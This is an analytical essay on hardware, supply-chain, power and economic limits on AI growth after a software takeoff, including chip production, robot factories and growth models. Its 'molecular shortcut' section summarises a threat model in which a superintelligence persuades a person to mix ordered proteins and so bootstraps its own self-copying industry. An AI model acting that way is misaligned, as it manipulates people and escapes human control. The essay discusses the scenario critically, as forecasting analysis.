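When software stops improving, effective compute can grow only as fast as companies make chips and connect them to power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, had not yet appeared in its sales figures by July.

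When growth is steady, the total stock of computing power rises at the same rate as quarterly sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the total's growth at 2.6-fold in a year, close to the rate for sales.

### The next factor of a thousand

Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, from chips and software together. Suppose AI takes over AI research, makes software 1,000 times as efficient within a year on existing chips, and then finds no further efficiency gains. That year would bring as much growth as three years at the recent rate. If growth then comes only from chips, at 2.5-fold a year, the next 1,000-fold increase takes about 7.5 years.

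| Years since the jump began | Effective compute with a jump, then chips alone | Effective compute on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 6,300 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 39,000 | 100,000 |
| 8.5 | 1 million | 300 million |

Growth is slower after the jump than before it, and by the fifth year the old trend would have overtaken the post-jump path. This comparison slightly favors the old trend, because that trend also depended on better software and would eventually have reached the same ceiling.

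Software progress would stop completely only at that ceiling. Below it, new chips can also run more AI researchers, who keep improving the software. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year, software eventually settles at the same growth rate, even with r at only 0.5. Effective compute then grows about sixfold a year, and the next 1,000-fold increase takes less than four years.

The wait also depends on what the chips are for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the index behind this figure also counts memory and the links between chips. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would increase 1,000-fold in 4.5 years. A laboratory could therefore add AI researchers faster than it could add computing power for training runs. But Epoch AI's *Is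 a compute crunch coming* warns of a likely shortage for agents that work with long documents and histories.

A single company can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. This can't last, because a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing and doubled its share every year would have all of it in a little over three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that for scaling to continue, the whole buildout would have to accelerate.

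Even 2.5-fold annual growth may be hard to sustain for the 7.5 years it would take to multiply computing by 1,000. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If that continues, a dollar would buy about eight times as much computing after 7.5 years, so a thousand times the computing would cost about 125 times as much. Companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, and 125 times that is roughly the output of the whole world economy today. Unless chips got cheaper much faster than they have, or the economy became much larger, growth would slow long before computing had increased 1,000-fold.

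*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion for the computing used in initial training. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until around 2050. But this forecast assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then. AI that had just made a thousandfold jump might well be such a success, so in this scenario lack of money seems to limit growth less than lack of machines.

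### From a design to a finished chip

A few companies, mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design nearly all the AI chips that Western laboratories use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers. Three other companies supply most of the fast memory, which TSMC then packages together with the processors. The finished chips go into data centres, which need electricity and cooling.

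How long it takes to get more computing depends on how much of this chain has to expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated the waits in 2025:

| What a company needs | Usual wait | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips from existing production | about 6 months | Outbidding other buyers |
| A data centre | 1–2 years | Prefabricated parts |
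| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Building in phases |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years | Faster delivery of equipment |
| A new chip factory | 4–5 years | Getting permits before the funding |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors prefer to see what one increase earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits should slow growth. On the 2025 trend, a single company would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this to about 2035. Sales figures for 2026 do not yet clearly show this slowdown.

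The hardest part of the chain to expand may be one kind of machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, works out how many AI chips they allow:

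1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, meaning enough chips to draw that much power, needs about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers.
2. Each of those wafers goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes almost 600,000 passes a year.
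4. One gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.

ASML makes about 70 machines a year and, by his estimate, will make slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. The machines built by then, added to the 250 to 300 already in use, would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they could produce about 200 gigawatts of chips a year. He estimates the current rate at 20 to 30 gigawatts.

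This allows a rough estimate of how long the present pace can last. Going from 20 or 30 gigawatts a year to 200 in four years means growth of 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. Chips also do more with each watt. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of about 32 percent a year. Together these give growth of 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, slightly below the recent rate, and that takes every EUV machine in the world. After 2030, another 100 machines a year would add only about 14 percent to the existing stock, and growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. The factor of 1,000 would then take about 13 years in total instead of 7.5. (Like Dylan Patel's own sums, this leaves out improvements to the machines, which could raise the figures considerably.)

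Money alone would not get the machines built much sooner. The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that their chips fill costs about $50 billion, so buyers could easily pay ASML more. But each machine contains mirrors that must have almost no defects, and parts that move at enormous acceleration yet must line up to within a few billionths of a metre. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. The optics firm Carl Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people working on its share, all of them highly specialised. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it together again, which takes many months.

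Part of the shortage comes from low expectations of demand. By Dylan Patel's account, AI companies know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and suppliers further down the chain plan for fewer still because they doubt that demand will last. A visible jump in AI could change the suppliers' minds quickly, but training the people who make the mirrors would take much longer.

### Memory, packaging and the moving bottleneck

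People have predicted before that one component would hold back AI chip production, but growth has continued. In late 2024 the problem was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by building more capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many.

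Memory then became the main shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, and even for its EUV machines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

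The supply of processors has more slack. The same four companies used only about 11 percent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. In principle, AI companies could get about nine times as many wafers without any new factories by outbidding everyone else. Dylan Patel thinks they can take few more, because Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer, but Epoch AI's count suggests they could still have taken many more at the end of 2025. Extra processors are of little use without memory, however, and memory also needs EUV machines.

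So bottlenecks in this industry do ease when enough money is at stake, and the EUV estimate should not be treated as a hard limit. But packaging is far simpler than making lithography machines, and expanding it fivefold still took two years.

Finishing and installing the chips takes months more. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is finished. Some cloud companies then need six months to get new chips running, and about 15 percent of newly installed Nvidia Blackwell chips have to be removed for repair or replacement, by Dylan Patel's estimate.

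AI could speed up some of these stages much more than others. It could design processors, find the causes of manufacturing defects, and look for ways to run existing machines faster. ASML, for example, is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would help each machine process more wafers an hour. If AI helped solve such problems, output could rise without more machines. Polishing mirrors, reassembling a machine in a customer's factory, and pouring concrete would still require people, or robots that can replace them.

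### Data centres and electricity

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2, the next largest. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Such sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same power. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling in about 16 months, slower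 than the recent pace, but a company that starts building in the next few months could still beat it.

Getting electricity is often the slowest part of such a project. Connecting a data centre to the grid requires permits and a wait in a queue. Many companies therefore generate their own power on site, usually from gas. Only three manufacturers make the large, efficient turbines that gas power stations use, and together they could supply about 60 gigawatts a year for all their customers. Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Dwarkesh Patel recalls in the interview that Elon Musk told him the wait for the blades of one turbine runs beyond 2030.

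Dylan Patel nevertheless expects power to hold AI back less than chips will. Companies can also use ship engines, adapted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These usually cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. If its price doubled, an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip would cost the owner about $1.50 instead of $1.40. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts on order for data centres. He expects about half of the capacity companies add at the end of the decade to run on power generated on site.

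He also sees room for data centres on the existing grid. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest days of summer, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the year. If batteries or backup generators covered those few peak hours, data centres could use about a fifth of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts. He admits that regulations would make this difficult.

Construction workers may be scarcer than generators. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, needed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Companies can reduce on-site work by having factories deliver whole rows of computers with the cooling and wiring already installed.

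This is a persuasive case that power can keep up with chips until about 2030, though it comes from one analyst and relies partly on orders that manufacturers haven't delivered yet. It doesn't cover the full thousandfold increase. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 32 percent a year, chips will do about eight times as much per watt after 7.5 years, so the power added each year would have to be about 125 times as large as now. That is roughly 2,500 to 3,800 gigawatts a year, or several times the whole American grid.

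### A model of the hardware delay

How long would a shortage of hardware hold up an AI whose software was ready? In Burtsev's model, the answer depends on physical headroom, the computing power available when software reaches human level divided by the amount that human-level AI needs. With a headroom of 2, the world has twice as much as it needs. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and that supply grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which is about 28 percent. The wait for enough hardware is then

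$$\text{years after human-level software} = \frac{\ln(100/\text{headroom})}{\text{growth rate}}$$

His example uses the weak self-amplification scenario, in which software takes 11.8 years to get from human level to superintelligence. If the headroom is 8, the hardware is ready after 10.1 years, so it causes no delay. With a headroom of 2, the hardware is ready after 15.6 years, and superintelligence arrives 3.8 years late. With a headroom of 0.75, there is too little hardware even for human-level AI, which is delayed by about 14 months, and superintelligence arrives 7.7 years late.

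But 28 percent a year is far below the observed rate. For growth of 2.5-fold a year, the continuous rate is 0.92, and the 15.6 years shrink to 4.3. That removes the delay in this scenario, though not in those where software improves faster. With a headroom of 2 throughout:

| Scenario | Time needed by software | Delay if hardware grows 28 percent a year | Delay if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year |
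|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-amplification | 11.8 years | 3.8 years | none |
| Transient takeoff | 2.7 years | 13 years | 1.6 years |
| Rapid transition | 5 months | 15 years | 3.8 years |

At the observed rate, superintelligence arrives 4.3 years after human-level software in both of the faster scenarios, because the hardware limit makes very different software takeoffs end at the same time. This limit matters most when software improves very quickly.

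The result depends heavily on the factor of 100, which Burtsev chose for illustration. The wait would be 1.8 years if superintelligence needed 10 times as much computing as human-level AI, and 9.3 years if it needed 10,000 times as much. The supply of hardware in this model also grows at a fixed rate, whatever AI can do, though an AI at human level in every kind of research could presumably help to speed up that growth.

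### AI that designs and builds chips

Forethought describes two feedback loops that could follow the software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

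The feedback loops in chip research and chip production would probably start later than the one in software. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from experienced staff to apprentices at companies outside the AI industry, so AI laboratories have little data to train models on. Chip experiments are also physical, so feedback is slower than in software. Chip production needs advanced robots too, and robotics has progressed slowly by the standards of AI.

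Forethought's estimates of the chance that progress accelerates once AI does all the work are nevertheless higher for these loops than for software:

| What AI has taken over | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| AI software only | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | about 65% |
| AI software and chip technology | about 75% |
| Chip production only | about 80% |
| All three | about 90% |

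The estimate for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which the computing power a dollar buys doubled about five times each time total research and development on computing hardware doubled. AI would produce fewer doublings, because that total includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. But acceleration requires only slightly more than one doubling of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research, which leaves a wide margin.

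In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is exactly enough to keep the growth rate steady. If the robots also get better at the work, growth accelerates. Scarce raw materials could slow growth, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

All these percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. They also concern acceleration rather than speed, and a loop that starts slowly can accelerate for years before anyone notices much difference.

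Better chips could end a slow phase much sooner than new factories could. Suppose the world's AI chips have a total computing power of 100 units. If that total has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 of those units are less than a year old. Now suppose AI designs a chip that does ten times as much computing with the same wafers and electricity. In a year, the same factories would produce 600 units instead of 60, and the total would rise to 700, compared with 250 on the present trend.

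A chip with ten times today's performance is within the physical limits, since chips of today's kind could improve about 200-fold. Performance per chip has lately grown about 1.6-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement would normally take almost five years. If AI did the research five times as fast, it would take about one year. But one of the easiest sources of improvement is nearly exhausted. Designers made chips faster by having them calculate with less precise numbers, and common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so AI would need to find the next tenfold gain somewhere else.

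The loop could also reach its limit early, because two tenfold improvements would use up most of the 200-fold potential of today's kind of chip. Further progress would then need new kinds of chips, and probably new equipment to make them. A new design can often go into production immediately, but an improved EUV machine has to be built and installed in a factory first. Computing power might therefore rise in steps, with a quick gain from new designs and then another wait for equipment.

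The chip-production loop has the longest initial delay. If a laboratory's AI ordered new factories on the day its software stopped improving, and they took as long to build as they do now, the first would open four or five years later. At its present pace of growth, chip production would increase computing nearly a hundredfold over five years, so growth during the wait would be slow only compared with the jump.

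Forethought expects AI to shorten lead times by automating the quickest steps first, such as the final assembly of a factory, and using the gains to speed up the rest. The slowest work is furthest back in the supply chain, where companies build the machines that make parts for EUV machines.

The slow phase may be followed by a second acceleration. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, nobody would notice the slow phase, because software improves at least a millionfold and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips. That much effective compute would help design better factories, but whether they could be built in months depends on how quickly AI can acquire machines that do physical work. Dylan Patel's account of ASML suggests that much of the delay comes from skilled manual work and testing.

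## How fast AI could expand the physical economy

Factories, machines and medicines take time to build and test, however quickly an AI designs them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what would hold back AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five limits:

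- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same problem.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a huge increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead.
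- Laws, habits and governments get in the way. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. For example, AI might develop laboratory tests on cells to replace slow animal experiments.

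His main example is biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

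Amodei is also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if projects can run in parallel but the steps within each project must happen in order. Suppose every project needs five successive rounds of experiments, and each round takes a year. With enough laboratories, AI could run a thousand projects at once, but each would still take five years.

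### An experiment that takes a lifetime

Amodei predicts that AI-driven medicine could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but adds in a footnote that we might not know it had happened until much later. In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 people aged 60 get a new drug and another 10,000 don't. If 1 in 100 untreated people dies each year and the drug halves that risk, about 100 untreated people and 50 treated people die in the first year. That difference is too large to put down to chance, so a year is enough to show that the drug has an effect.

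To find out whether a drug lets 60-year-olds live to 150, researchers have to wait 90 years. Enrolling a million participants would make the first-year result more precise but wouldn't show what happens at 120. Amodei suggests finding a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably measures ageing. Researchers could then test one drug after another quickly, but they can't confirm that a biomarker predicts survival to 140 until somebody reaches that age.

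People could take the drug and benefit from it long before the proof is complete. Most medicines also need far less time. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small effect takes a huge study.

Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit what AI can do. One reply in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, is that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This reply is stronger for machines than for medicines, because engineers can test many machines in hours, and a robot that builds other robots adds to the labor available for the next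 job.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe how physical production could start to feed on itself. They expect three stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People who follow instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots that build robots and factories | The stock doubles about once a year |
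| Nanotechnology | Machines built on the scale of molecules | The stock doubles in days or weeks |

The first stage doesn't require robots. An AI could watch through a headset camera while a beginner wires a building, and explain each step. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could join the physical workforce. If that doubled the number of physical workers, each would have to produce five times as much to reach the tenfold figure. That is a lot to expect from better instructions, so much of the gain would have to come from better machines and factories that run around the clock.

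We can check the one-year figure for the second stage against ordinary economic data. An economy grows quickly if it produces a lot relative to its stock of machines and buildings and puts much of that output into expanding the stock. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses typical figures: the stock is worth 2.5 years of output, investment takes 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. The stock then grows by 3 percent a year (20 divided by 2.5, minus 5) and doubles in 23 years. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output, the stock would grow by 35 percent a year and double in a little over two years. If machines also ran day and night and so produced twice as much, the doubling time would fall to roughly a year. Much of today's stock is housing, which robots don't need, so growth could be faster still.

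How fast AI could expand the physical economy depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate. If the first robots can do a thousandth of the physical work that people do, they need ten doublings to match the human workforce, which takes a decade at one doubling a year.

This growth can stay fast even when construction takes years. If a mine takes three years to build, robots can still double every year, provided they start building today the mines they will need in three years, when there will be eight times as many robots. Each existing mine would have to supply enough metal for five or six new mines every year. This looks easy for iron, since a large iron mine ships many times the weight of its own equipment in a year. It would be harder for metals that make up only a tiny part of the ore.

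*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses why the case for a feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. Robot production, like chip production, can grow without new ideas, whereas a software laboratory always needs them. The paper also discusses doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources would set on growth.

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the third stage partly on experience curves. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total produced so far doubles. Suppose that each doubling of the robot stock similarly takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the eighteenth takes about eight days, and all eighteen take less than five years. The stock would then be about 260,000 times its original size.

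If the robot economy started at the size of today's economy, it would reach the limit of Earth's solar energy before it could double every week. Solar energy on Earth leaves room for roughly 3,000-fold growth, which fewer than twelve doublings would use up. By then, a doubling would still take about a month. Weekly doublings on Earth therefore require a much smaller starting point or machines that need much less energy.

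The other argument for very short doubling times comes from biology. A reader of *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and suggests growing large biological robots from small, fast-breeding ones. One gram that doubles every two days becomes a billion tonnes in 100 days. But flies double that quickly only while they have food, which other organisms have to make first. The swarm would outgrow the food that farms could provide well before it weighed a billion tonnes.

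### The molecular shortcut

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sketches a way a superintelligence could skip the robots and the factories. Living cells contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. An AI that understood proteins well enough could design some that assemble themselves into a very small factory. It would email the DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuade somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. That first factory would build tougher machinery, which could copy itself using sunlight and the elements in air. Bacteria can double in as little as 20 minutes, so the AI could have its own industry within weeks.

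This plan leaves little time for trial and error, and Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI would need much. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he argues that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from a little evidence. He writes that if such a reasoner watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

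But considering a hypothesis is much easier than confirming it. Three frames of a falling apple fit Newton's theory just as well as Einstein's, and people needed careful astronomical measurements to choose between them. Amodei makes the same point about particle physics.

The history of protein research supports both to some extent. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes that would have taken researchers months or years to work out in a laboratory. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. Intelligence therefore replaced many experiments, but it relied on the results of earlier ones.

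A self-copying factory is also much harder to design than a single protein. Suppose it needs 1,000 different parts and the AI gets each design right 99 percent of the time. The chance that everything works at the first attempt is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9 percent, it is 37 percent. Unless the AI were extremely accurate, it would have to build, test and correct its designs. This could still be quick, because many experiments on molecules and bacteria take only days. Fifty rounds of one week each would take about a year, which is much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

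Chemists have raised a more basic doubt about the tougher machinery. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular factories, debated the issue in 2003 with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that tools made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without such tools. Smalley answered that these work in water, which limits what they can make.

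Life proves that molecular machines can copy themselves, but it produces wood, bone and shell, not computer chips. Yudkowsky's plan depends on getting from soft biological machinery to harder, more versatile kinds, which nobody has done. We know of no physical law that forbids this, but we wouldn't base a forecast of the next few years on it.

### When the slowest tasks hold back the economy

Most economists who study growth expect much slower growth. US income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as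 productive.

Jones's explanation is that production consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones, which he calls weak links, limit the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he gives the example of computers that invert matrices (a standard calculation with tables of numbers) very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti work out how much this matters. Suppose AI performs some group of tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of gross domestic product (GDP), output is multiplied by

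$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. The formula gives these results:

| Tasks that AI does without limit | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
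| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

So even free and unlimited thinking would make the economy only 19 percent larger if nothing else changed. But this calculation leaves the former office workers idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and doubled the amount of physical work, the same method, with σ at 0.3, gives a 48 percent rise in output. That's well short of Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase in physical output, but much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things.

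GDP weights goods and services by their prices, which fall as things become abundant. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the US economy. If robots made it infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than 5 percent, according to the formula with σ at 0.3. An industrial explosion could therefore fill the country with factories but add little to GDP growth, as long as people still wanted nurses, land and other things that robots couldn't supply.

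### The growth paths

The static calculation leaves out feedback, because AI can also help produce the ideas that make further automation possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation and assumed that tasks pass from people to machines at a given rate. In their model, bottlenecks could hold growth back, but growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing goods and ideas.

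Jones and Tonetti add data and let progress determine the rate of automation. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in the US private economy in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. In their account, the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in productivity would not have happened.

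They then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the other, all machines improve as quickly as computers have, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

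The strength of the feedback in each future is measured by a number that works like the exponent $m$ in the simplest growth equation, so growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow future and 2.06 in the fast one. With an exponent of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent a year, the simple equation would reach infinity after about 23 years. In the full model, this takes about 40 years because weak links slow growth.

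Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 3 percent of all tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the slow future, though, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, so people in the first decades couldn't tell from the growth figures whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for stagnation.

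These estimates are less certain than their decimal places imply. Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half as high, machines' lead over people shrinks from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. They also lowered their estimate of the gain by 2060 from 19 percent in a January draft to 13 percent in the March version. The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the United States hasn't had. If that acceleration is still to come, all the scenario's dates should be later.

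### Whether robots arrive in time

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The fastest path Jones has presented reaches 13 percent by then. The essay attributes nearly all of this gap to disagreement about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. It expects this around 2030, while the slow future in the model implies the 2040s or later.

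Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that robots will soon do any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the rest don't matter for building more factories. Once no essential task needs a person, the remaining weak links are things like energy, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and automated tasks no longer matters.

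We think this is right on the central point. If the share of tasks that people still do keeps shrinking at its past rate of about 1.7 percent a year, it will take 41 years to halve. A robot that could learn any physical job would break that trend within a few years, and a model fitted to the trend can't predict whether such a robot is coming. The essay's evidence for its date is weaker. It relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which cover work done on computers, and on the assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern.

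### Epoch AI's faster model

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, produces much faster growth. It describes how spending on chips and research increases effective compute, how effective compute automates tasks, and how the resulting growth pays for more investment. Its default settings give world growth of 23 percent in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast in which two sceptical hosts review the model. The world economy is growing at about 3 percent a year, so that forecast will almost certainly be wrong.

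The difference from Jones and Tonetti comes mostly from what sets the pace of automation. They base it on seventy years of history. In GATE it depends on effective compute, which has lately grown about tenfold a year, so AI can automate in a few years work that would have taken decades to automate on the historical trend. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that a country normally can't increase its workforce by investing more, but it can once chips do the work.

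GATE leaves out many frictions that would slow growth. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that it ignores regulation, law and social resistance, and so avoids the question of what to expect in practice. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a version that adds other frictions, with uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs instantly. Once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, world output in this version still grows by 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. The added frictions therefore matter less than the assumption that more effective compute will keep automating tasks, including manual ones.

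### Slow adoption

Even a technology that works well can take decades to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will follow this pattern. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and people using those products. The last step depends on how fast organisations can change. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners put one big motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, counts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", people who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades.

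Self-driving cars fit this view. Jones notes that in 2005 driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US military, yet more than twenty years later most drivers are still human.

Adoption can also look slower when measured by the share of firms than by the share of workers. *AI and Scale* (2026) models automation by computer vision, such as cameras that inspect products. A company has to pay to train a system for each task before it saves any money, so large companies adopt first. In the model, only 23 percent of US firms use computer vision by 2035, but those firms employ 60 percent of workers.

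The history of electric motors is a good guide to what existing companies will do with AI, but a weaker guide to an industrial explosion, because a company that builds a new factory around robots has no old one to reorganise. AI that can do a whole job might also need less reorganisation than a tool that does part of one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore seems strongest for hospitals, schools and government offices, and weakest for a new factory built where it is welcome, though its builders would still need land, permits and grid connections.

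### What has shown up in GDP so far

So far, AI's largest measurable effect on the economy has come from spending on building it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4 percent of GDP (Fortune, 2025). Furman added that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss.

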